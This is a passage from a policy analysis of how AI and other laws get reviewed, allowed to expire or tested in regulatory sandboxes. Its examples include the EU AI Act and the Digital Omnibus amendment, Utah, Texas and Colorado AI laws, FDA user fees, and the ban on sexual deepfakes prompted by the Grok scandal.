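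A substantial portion of the possible high-risk incidents involved uses already on the list, such as an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to needless investigations. The Commission decided that cameras detecting traffic offences posed a lower risk than the listed police uses because the penalties are milder. Many other incidents were political disinformation campaigns, mostly with deepfakes. These fall under the area of democratic processes but do not clearly match any listed use, so the Commission marked them for further monitoring.

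The exercise could find uses missing from the list but was little help in finding uses that should come off it, because a low incident count does not show that a use is harmless. The first review therefore mostly looked for places where the Act was too lax. The White House's request for comments on federal rules that hinder AI, by contrast, was biased toward finding rules that were too strict.

### The gap the report found

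The report's main finding was that the Act did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that those bans did not apply, because a system that makes a fake nude image of someone does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

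The conclusion came too late to put the subject on the agenda. Bertuzzi reported in March that the Commission had already told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, members of Parliament and governments were pressing for an explicit ban in the negotiations on the amendment. The review gave them the Commission's legal analysis, which mattered because a new ban would have been pointless if the old ones already covered the conduct. But the ban is not an example of a review clause prompting lawmakers to act.

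The Commission marked about ten other subjects for monitoring without proposing changes on any of them. It asked national authorities to look out for harmful systems that the lists miss, and said that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, should also produce evidence. It could have said, for example, what number or kind of harms from companion chatbots would lead it to propose high-risk status for them. Leaving that open preserves flexibility, but it also allows a subject to stay on a monitoring list for years without anyone having failed to do their job.

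### Whether officials carry out reviews

A delay of nine months is about normal for the EU. The Court of Auditors found that 69 of the 85 reviews due from four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and 16 months for full evaluations. Member states caused some of the delays by applying laws late or not sending in data, but the Commission rarely explained the delays to legislators.

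Of 34 laws from the same departments, adopted between 2014 and 2016, 32 had a review clause. The wording was often unclear. Clauses required a "review", a "report on the results of the application" or an "evaluation of the implementation", terms with no agreed meaning. Nine of the 34 laws did not require member states to collect data, so the people reviewing them may find that the figures they need do not exist.

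Legislators seldom responded to these reports, even though they had asked for them. Parliament reacted to 17 of the 77 within six months, and the Council, which represents the member states, reacted to 27. They may have used others later, but the auditors could not easily trace such use.

In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that the official vehicle emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more on the road than the law allowed. Two months later the Commission ignored this finding in its impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to behave differently during tests. The review had not discovered any cheating, and a better test might not have prevented it. But the Commission knew that its main measure of harm was unreliable and did not act on this when it next had the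 chance.

Review clauses at least make reviews more likely. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, studied which EU laws the Commission had evaluated and how well. Coverage was patchy, with no clear upward trend, and the Commission seldom evaluated laws unless it had to. They suggest this may be because an evaluation can lead to repeal or to changes the Commission does not want, in which case review clauses would be most valuable for the laws that officials like best.

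### Britain and Australia

British departments generally have to review any regulation with a significant effect on business within five years. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, report that departments complete fewer than 40% of these reviews on time. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, the watchdog that checks the quality of the reviews. In 2025 the committee began publishing the backlog and writing to the senior official in each department that had fallen behind. The number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December. It was still 47 in May 2026, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026).

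By November, 40 reviews were overdue, as Gibson (2026) reported in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*. The number falls slowly because new reviews keep becoming overdue. The transport department, for example, completed seven of its nine overdue reviews in six months, but four more passed their deadline in that time, leaving six. Publicity seems to help, since the biggest fall came in the first months after the committee began naming departments. But several departments missed the completion date they had promised and then promised another, and the only consequence was another letter.

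Australia completes nearly all the reviews it requires. Gibson and Kenche attribute this to pressure from the prime minister, whose department publishes a list of outstanding reviews and presses the ministers responsible to complete them. They base this explanation on a conversation with the head of the office that runs the system, who is not a neutral source. Australia also requires fewer reviews, mainly of rules with substantial or widespread economic effects and of rules that ministers adopted without a proper impact assessment. An AI law could do the same by requiring a few well-funded reviews instead of one every year.

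A completed review may still change nothing. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a review recommended an amendment on good evidence and no action followed. The report gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens. The committee wants each recommendation to have a timetable and a named official responsible for it. One reader commented that ministers gain far more from announcing a new policy than from revising an old one, which seems to be the underlying reason recommendations are ignored.

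Reviewers also face a different question from the one legislators faced. Gibson and Kenche note that removing a rule is not the same as never having introduced it, because companies have already adapted. Suppose a hypothetical rule costs companies €300 million once and €20 million a year afterwards, and prevents €50 million of harm a year. Over its first five years, it costs €400 million and prevents €250 million of harm, so legislators should not have passed it if they expected it to last only that long. But after five years, companies have already spent the €300 million, and keeping the rule costs €20 million a year to prevent €50 million of harm. A reviewer could therefore conclude both that passing the rule was a mistake and that the government should keep it. New companies would still have to pay the initial cost, so the answer also depends on how many are likely to enter the market.

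### Reviews that pay for their own evidence

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a panel of independent scientists. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that prepare to update their rules and work to produce the knowledge they will need. They write that, in principle, old rules should fit current knowledge as well as they fitted what experts knew when officials wrote them.

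Fine particles, the soot and dust that lodge in the lungs, are a good example. In 1997 the EPA set its first limit on them, an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry disputed the two large health studies behind it. The federal government paid for a major research programme, and the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car makers fund jointly, had independent scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 they broadly confirmed the original results. The EPA kept the annual limit in 2006, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Even with all this evidence, the limit remained politically contested, and in 2025 a new administration asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

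These reviews are often late too, but Americans can sue to force them. The review that produced the 1997 limit went ahead after the American Lung Association took the EPA to court and a judge set a deadline. EU governments can similarly sue the Commission. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for setting criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. A member state could in theory do the same over a late Article 112 report.

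Like the AI Act's test for removing a high-risk use, the EPA's reviews do not consider costs. In 2001 the US Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not do so when it sets these limits. The reviews therefore produce excellent evidence on harm, while states deal with costs when they decide how to meet the limits.

### What an expiry date changes

If legislators do nothing, a law with a review clause stays in force, while a law with a sunset provision expires. When both repeal and renewal need the consent of two chambers and only one chamber wants to keep the law, a sunset provision ends a law that would otherwise have survived. If both chambers want to keep the law but one cares less about losing it, that chamber can demand changes in return for its vote to renew.

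An expiry date therefore protects better against a rule that is too strict than against one that is too lax, because a lapse normally leaves less regulation. The reverse is true when the temporary law grants a permission, because its lapse brings back the underlying stricter rule.

Uncertainty about renewal can also raise compliance costs. Suppose a company can comply by hand for €90,000 a year, or spend €200,000 on a system that cuts the yearly cost to €20,000. If the law lasts five years, the system is cheaper, at €300,000 against €450,000. If the law expires after two years, working by hand is cheaper, at €180,000 against €240,000. A company that sees less than about a 29% chance of renewal will therefore do the work by hand. Officials who measure compliance costs before the expiry date will find €90,000 a year, when a permanent law would have cost an average of €60,000 a year over five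 years. The expiry date would make the law look more burdensome than it needed to be, just when legislators were deciding whether to renew it.

### Utah's AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required people in regulated occupations, such as doctors, to disclose when clients were dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to do so when asked. It also set up a state office for AI policy.

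In its early 2025 session, the legislature moved the expiry date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Regulated professionals now have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or significant personal decisions, and a consumer who wants to know has to ask clearly.

Legislators did look again, and they changed the text. But they had less than a year of experience with the law, too little to judge whether disclosure had helped anyone. The short deadline also left businesses unsure for most of that year whether the law would outlast it. Because the duty was modest, the uncertainty probably did little harm. The same deadline on rules like the EU's high-risk requirements, which involve quality management systems and certificates, would have given companies a strong reason to delay compliance.

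### The EU's temporary rule on child abuse material

The EU has a temporary law that permits companies to scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Some companies had been doing this voluntarily, but in December 2020 a change in telecoms law extended strict confidentiality rules to messaging services and removed the legal basis for the scanning. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Over the following months, reports concerning the EU to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects companies' reports, fell by more than half.

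In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed scanning again. It was to last until August 2024, by which time legislators expected to have a permanent law. The Commission proposed one in 2022, but negotiations stalled over whether authorities could order companies to scan private and encrypted messages. In 2024 Parliament and the member states extended the exemption until 3 April 2026.

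The months without a legal basis offer a rare chance to measure the effects of a lapse. The number of reports is an imperfect signal, because some reports concern innocent images and a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse. But the fall shows how quickly companies react when they lose a permission.

The 2024 extension shows a weakness of sunset provisions. Legislators who agree only that a lapse would be bad can postpone the date without changing the substance. The expiry date also failed to produce good evidence. The law required companies and governments to report on the scanning, but they reported in different ways, and in December 2023 the Commission found the data insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption was proportionate. A standard reporting form in the original law would have helped the debate more than the deadline did.

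### Drug user fees and the five-year renewal

The US Congress has the longest experience using expiry dates to adjust a rule. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow drug approvals, it passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies pay the FDA a fee for each application, which the agency uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA commits to deciding on most applications by a target date. The law expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, and the current version runs until the end of September 2027.

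Each renewal reopens the terms, and renewals have both sped up reviews and strengthened safety oversight. The 1997 renewal cut the target time for reviewing an ordinary application from 12 months to ten. In 2007, three years after the maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it over heart risks, Congress used the renewal to give the FDA new powers to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Congress has a strong reason to renew on time because without the fees, the FDA would have to start dismissing reviewers, which would hurt drug companies as well as patients. In 2022 Congress finished on 30 September, the last possible day.

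That pressure is also a weakness, because the agency negotiates the targets with the industry that pays the fees. Review times are easy to measure and the companies care about them, while a safety problem may take years to appear.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked for signs that the deadlines had led to hasty decisions. After 1992, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 27.8.

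FDA staff replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so they would tend to finish close to the deadline even if nobody hurried.

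The bunching is clear, and reviewers racing a deadline probably missed some things. It is still uncertain how much harm resulted and whether it outweighed the benefit of getting good drugs to patients sooner. When Congress renewed the law in 2012, it kept the deadlines but started the clock for drugs with new active ingredients 60 days after the application arrived, which gave reviewers two more months.

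## Regulatory sandboxes as a source of evidence

A deadline makes lawmakers reconsider a rule without giving them new evidence about what would happen under a different one. A regulatory sandbox might provide that evidence. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test products under supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced the first one in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

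### From application to exit report

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) divides the British process into application, selection, testing and exit. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks whether the product is genuinely new, whether consumers would benefit and whether the company needs a sandbox. Each company that gets in has a case officer, who explains the rules and helps design the test. The company and the FCA also agree on safeguards. Examples in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* include extra capital and having a qualified adviser check software-generated investment advice. The company then serves a limited number of customers for about six months and reports regularly. At the end, it submits a final report and either applies for a permanent licence or rethinks its plans. In roughly the sandbox's first year, the FCA received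 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 companies reached testing.

The regulator could then change the rule based on what it learned, as American aviation officials eventually did after granting waivers to drone pilots. This step is easy to skip because, by the time the final report arrives, the company has its answer and the case officer has moved on to another company.

### Advice and waivers

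In a sandbox test, the FCA can grant a licence limited to the test, give individual guidance, waive a rule, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action. Guidance leaves the rule in place, but a waiver suspends it, and a promise not to enforce has a similar effect because the company can break the rule without a penalty.

Only a sandbox that waives a rule can show what happens without it. If a regulator helps ten companies write the documents that a rule requires, it will learn which questions confuse them and how long the work takes, which is good evidence on cost and unclear wording. But to learn whether customers would be worse off without the documents, it has to let some companies skip them.

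### What the British studies measured

Cornelli and colleagues studied how much capital the sandbox's fintechs, companies that use new technology to provide financial services, raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA chooses companies it thinks promising, so simply comparing them with outsiders would have been misleading. Companies had entered the sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the economists compared those already in it with those that would enter later, using a sample of 56. As a second check, they matched 54 of these with 158 companies that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

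Capital raised increased by about 15% after entry under both methods, which the economists put at $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. Companies that entered earlier had not been pulling ahead before entry, which supports the view that entry caused the rise.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Companies raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. The resulting percentage depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or in millions of dollars. If the chance of a deal rose by half and the deals stayed the same size, total capital would rise by about half, not 15%.

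Hellmann and colleagues, however, found that sandbox companies did better than similar outsiders but no better after entry than before, which suggests that the FCA had picked stronger companies. Their fundraising comparison had only 38 sandbox companies and 38 matches, so it could easily have missed a 15% effect. They also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. If outsiders benefit too, comparing them with participants understates the sandbox's effect.

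The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats a claim that companies that completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Selection probably explains why this figure is so much larger than the 15% from the more careful comparison.

Even a precise estimate of capital raised would be weak evidence of whether the financial rules were right. Investors fund companies they expect to be profitable, and a company can be profitable while its customers lose their savings. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), added that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents, but these are also benefits to companies.

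The rise is also a poor guide to loosening the rules because of what caused it. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after a company entered the sandbox, and larger for young companies and those whose chief executives had no background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the FCA's approval reassured investors and that its case officers made the rules easier to understand. If the gain came from approval, repealing a rule for everyone would not reproduce it, because repeal would not give any company the regulator's approval.

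### Europe's AI sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems the office supervises. Small companies would get priority, but many of those systems are ones that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which few small companies have. The law firm CMS, writing about the proposal, expected the EU-level sandbox to start in 2028, but the final text sets no date.

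Few national sandboxes were ready in time. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the extension in May 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports that in August 2025 Spain's was running, five countries were building theirs and 16 had not announced any plans. But the Future of Life Institute described Denmark's as operational in May 2025, and the chart *Global AI sandboxes overview* states that many member states have set one up. The counts probably differ because some countries already had data protection sandboxes that advised on AI.

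In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) doubts that countries have the capacity to run sandboxes well and questions whether companies will want to join. The Act mostly offers companies advice. A participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines under the Act, but it still has to meet the requirements and pay for any damage it causes. The main exception is that companies can reuse personal data for some projects in the public interest, under strict conditions. The sandboxes will therefore show how hard the high-risk rules are to follow, but not what would happen without those rules.

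Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025, which explain how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements but do not change them. Spain could still learn more from the sandbox, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and companies outside it are operating without them. If AESIA checked the 12 systems and a few dozen similar ones outside the sandbox for the same errors, it could roughly compare AI with and without the rules. It would have to do this before the rules apply to everyone.

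The Act also limits who can see sandbox results. According to *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the relevant article, the Commission can read a company's exit report only if the company agrees, and the public can read it only if both the company and the national authority agree. A company whose system did badly has a strong reason to refuse, so the published reports could look as reassuring as New York's published hiring audits. The European Commission acknowledged this tension in its draft sandbox rules, which ask authorities to share what they learn while respecting confidentiality.

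National authorities must also publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, according to Blue Note Logic's list of duties under the Act. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first report will be due in August 2028, the month the Commission's review of the high-risk areas is due, which is too late to inform that review.

### Norway, Utah, Texas and Britain

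Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. It gives advice only, and it publishes reports on its projects. In one project, the Norwegian welfare agency wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need more help. The authority concluded in 2022 that the agency could probably use such a tool, but that it was doubtful whether the law allowed the agency to train it on past clients' records. The project produced useful evidence of a gap in Norwegian law without a waiver, but only legislators could change the law.

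Utah's AI policy office can sign agreements that reduce a company's fines or give it time to fix a violation before it is penalized. The office chose mental health as its first subject and talked to therapists, researchers and companies. In late 2024 it reached its first agreement, with ElizaChat, which makes a chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, restricts advertising and bars companies from selling what users tell the chatbots.

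This is the clearest case of a rule that followed from an AI sandbox office's work, and it made Utah's regulation stricter. But the ElizaChat agreement was only a few months old when the law passed, so the law must owe much more to the office's interviews and research than to any test results.

In January 2026 Utah announced a test that could produce better evidence. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors have checked an initial batch in each class of medicine. If doctors keep checking a sample of the later renewals, Utah will find out how often they would have refused one. The agreement covers only Doctronic and did not change the state's general prescribing rules.

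Since 1 January 2026, Texas has let companies apply to test AI systems in a regulatory sandbox for up to 36 months with some state rules waived, although the state cannot waive the bans in its AI law. Participants report every quarter, and the state's Department of Information Resources must send legislators a yearly report that recommends changes to the law. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so legislators will have their first regular chance to act on a recommendation in January 2027.

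The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would test AI in fields such as health care and transport while the government suspended or altered particular rules. The government ruled out relaxing some protections, including workers' rights, and asked for views on making successful changes permanent. The Lab would test rules as well as products, whereas the FCA's sandbox tested rules only when it granted a waiver. IAPP's *Global AI sandboxes* notes that the US federal government also favours AI sandboxes.

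### What volunteers can show

Companies that volunteer for a sandbox are probably more careful than most, and the regulator watches them more closely than it could watch a whole market. For both reasons, a product looks safer in a sandbox than it would be if the rule were lifted for everyone.

Sandbox results are still useful despite this bias because its direction is known. If careful companies under close supervision still hurt customers once a regulator waives a rule, the rule is probably needed. If they hurt nobody, the regulator has learned little about careless companies. The advice companies receive in a sandbox also affects results in a known direction. If companies cannot meet a requirement even with a case officer's help, other companies are unlikely to meet it without that help.

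Small samples are a harder problem to fix. If none of 12 companies causes serious harm during a test, the true share of similar companies that would do so could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The 12 companies may make 100,000 decisions between them, which is enough to measure common errors in their 12 systems, but another company's system may behave quite differently.

A regulator may also become attached to the companies it has picked. The FCA presented it as a benefit that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group went on towards a wider launch. That could equally mean that the FCA had admitted companies that would have launched anyway, or that the tests seldom stopped a bad product. Marcelin also worries that AI companies may shop around for the least demanding national sandbox. Regulators would lose much of what they learn from daily contact with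 companies if they were kept at a distance, so it seems better to let them run the tests and have someone else judge the results.

### A test that could change a rule

Suppose a state requires a person to check every rejection that a hiring tool makes, and employers complain about the cost. The regulator could set out to test whether dropping the check would raise the share of wrong rejections by more than one percentage point. It would recruit employers and waive the requirement for half of their applications, chosen at random by computer. Both halves would come from the same employers, so a difference between them could not be due to volunteers being unusually careful. The difference might still be larger at careless employers.

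The company and the regulator have to agree on how to measure harm before the test begins, or they will be tempted to choose whichever measure looks best. In this test, a rejection could count as wrong if two experienced recruiters, who do not know which half the application came from, agree that the person deserved an interview. Employers could then interview the applicants the tool wrongly rejected, so that they do not miss out because of the test.

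If 5% of rejections are wrong in each half, the test needs about 5,900 rejections per half to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-percentage-point rise in that rate. If the two recruiters each spend ten minutes on a file, they would need about 3,900 hours in total, which would cost roughly $157,000 at $40 an hour. That is expensive for a small agency but cheap compared with what the rule costs employers. If the check takes six minutes, it costs them $4 per rejection, or $4 million for every million rejections.

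The result would also show how much the rule costs for each wrongful rejection it prevents. If wrongful rejections rose from 5% to 7% of all rejections without the check, the check would prevent two for every 100 rejections at a cost of $400, or $200 each. Legislators could then debate whether preventing a wrongful rejection is worth $200, which is much more useful than debating whether the rule is "burdensome". The regulator should announce beforehand which results would lead it to propose a change, so that it doesn't respond to an awkward finding by just ordering more study.

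European governments have taken a small step towards this. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes, including temporary exemptions and guidance on collecting and evaluating results. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up. The principles are not binding, and a Commission text on Europalov describes them as meant for areas that EU law does not yet cover, so the AI Act's sandboxes keep their own rules on secrecy.

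National authorities could work within those rules by asking each company to agree to publication when it applies to join the sandbox, before anyone knows how its system will perform.

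## Two AI laws rewritten before they applied: the EU and Colorado

In 2026 the European Union and Colorado each rewrote an AI law before its main duties took effect. Lawmakers therefore had no record of what companies spent to comply, which products the duties drove away, or how much harm they prevented. The EU acted mainly because preparations for its law were running late. Colorado acted after objections from its governor and companies, a lawsuit, and federal pressure.

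### From proposal to law in the EU

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Those rules would apply as planned unless Parliament and the member states finished work on the proposal by then. According to Niestadt, the member states settled their position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to nine. The full Parliament then backed the plan by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

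The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the member states' vote on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

Parliament and the member states changed a good deal of what the Commission had proposed:

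| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | 12 months after that confirmation, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it but need not reach a set level |
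| Registration of exempted systems | No longer required | Required, with less information |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Where necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfake tools | No ban | Ban, with time to adapt until 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk rules | Requirements under the EU's machinery law |

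The European Commission skipped an impact assessment partly because, according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), there were no policy options that "could meaningfully be tested and compared". Yet legislators chose a different option from the Commission's on every subject in the table. The proposal's savings estimate also no longer fits the law, because its largest item depended on ending companies' duty on AI literacy.

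The final law fixes the start dates at the latest ones the Commission's version allowed, so the delay no longer depends on when the standards are ready. Under the Commission's version, the rules for listed uses would have started in September 2027 if the standards had been ready that March. Under the final law, they start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready earlier.

In return, companies know when the rules start. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these two dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link so that no small company would have to comply without standards. The consumer federation BEUC opposed the delay, but asked in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that any extension at least be unconditional, strictly limited in time and non-renewable. The final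 dates are unconditional, but another amendment could move them again.

### Why late standards are not evidence of strictness

According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the delay happened because the standards and the national authorities that have to supervise companies were late. The Commission's proposal also mentioned delays in appointing the bodies that certify systems.

These facts concern readiness. Standards bodies can miss deadlines and governments can be slow to appoint supervisors however strict the rules are. The facts were a good reason to postpone the rules, but not to change what the rules require of companies. They were also unusually solid evidence, since anyone can check whether a standard exists.

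Much of what companies asked for did not require a new law either. In the survey of AI Pact signatories, 72% told the European Commission that the most helpful measure would be a single platform with all the guidance and compliance tools. The Commission had launched one by the time it published its proposal.

Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gave itself more time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) similarly warns clients not to treat the extension as a reason to wait, because the risk management, documentation and assessment duties are the same and take a long time to meet.

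Raposo is right that the postponement did not change the substance of the rules. But nobody has measured the cost of meeting the high-risk duties, so neither her claim that they are excessive nor the view that they are about right has been tested. Cutting the duties in 2026 would have rested on even weaker evidence than postponing them did.

### Systems that escape the rules for longer

The delay will also keep some systems exempt after December 2027. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus on AI clarifies that the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly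 change the design.

Postponing the rules gives companies 16 more months to bring tools to market under this exemption. It also rewards them for launching just before the deadline and then avoiding significant changes, including improvements. Software companies tend to update their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon, though nobody knows how many.

The exemption would also give researchers a set of hiring tools outside the Act's rules, which they would otherwise lack. They could compare the error rates of tools launched in the autumn of 2027 with those of tools launched in early 2028. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies with weak tools have the most reason to launch early. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing the same tools before and after they lose the exemption.

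### Changes that did alter the EU's rules

The amendment's most important change apart from dates narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A feature that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission had planned to deal with this in guidelines, but legislators wrote it into the law because the old definition was unclear and risked covering systems that posed little danger. That is evidence of a problem with the wording, and a clearer definition is a sensible response.

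Industry pressure led to the change for machinery. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations sent legislators a joint statement asking them to use existing product safety laws to regulate AI in all the products those laws cover. Legislators agreed only for machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties if the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

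Removing a duplicate duty saves money without lowering protection only if the two duties are equivalent. European doctors' organisations warned that revisions of sectoral laws, such as the one on medical devices, could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect. The Commission has about a year to compare the requirements product by product, and publishing the results would make the comparison more useful.

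Industry wanted the Act's fundamental rights assessment merged with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. The two remain separate, but companies may copy or refer to the relevant parts of the GDPR assessment in the AI Act one. This saves them from repeating work, though they must still answer the questions specific to the AI Act.

The AI literacy duty is unusual because it had applied since February 2025, although national authorities could not yet enforce it. BEUC argued that a lack of enforcement cases was no reason to weaken it. The legislators' compromise keeps a duty on companies but removes the requirement for a "sufficient level" of knowledge, a phrase that had worried companies because each national authority could have decided what was sufficient. The new wording is easier to satisfy and harder to enforce, since almost any training programme seems to count.

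Legislators sided with consumer groups and data protection authorities on registration, so a company that exempts its own system from the high-risk rules must still enter it in the public database. BEUC had argued that without registration, outsiders could not see how often companies exempt themselves, or in which sectors and countries. This was the one decision in the amendment that clearly preserved evidence for later reviews. If 90% of hiring tools are exempt in one country and 20% in another, officials will have found a problem that cost surveys cannot detect.

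### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes had a different origin from the postponement. Agence Europe describes the ban as a response to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised images, which spread on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

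Niestadt showed in March that the member states had included a ban in their position five days before the parliamentary committees did, though Lewis Silkin credits Parliament with introducing the ban during the final negotiations. The two sides therefore agreed on the principle before they started to negotiate, which helps explain how an addition to a simplification law became binding within about seven months of the scandal.

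Under the ban, a company may not sell a tool whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably makes such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The ban excludes cartoons, as well as realistic pictures in which the intimate parts are covered. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, so the ban does not apply to some of the conduct that prompted it.

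Here lawmakers did have evidence that the Act was too lax. The harm was large and well documented, and the Commission's legal view was that no existing ban covered it. Lawmakers hardly needed a cost estimate for tools that exist only to undress people, because such tools have almost no legitimate use. General image generators are a harder case, because the cost of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards could vary widely with how authorities read the phrase, and nobody estimated it.

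Job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool seldom have proof like the Grok pictures. The same amendment delayed the Act's high-risk protections for them by 16 months.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad US state law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers of these systems and companies that used them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects that result from an AI system. Most companies that used such a system also had to assess its impact at least once a year, tell people about it, explain decisions that went against them and offer an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

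Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 but published his reservations the same day. He worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that the law regulated the results of using AI regardless of anyone's intent. Compliance figures could not have confirmed or refuted the second objection, because it was one of principle. Polis asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026.

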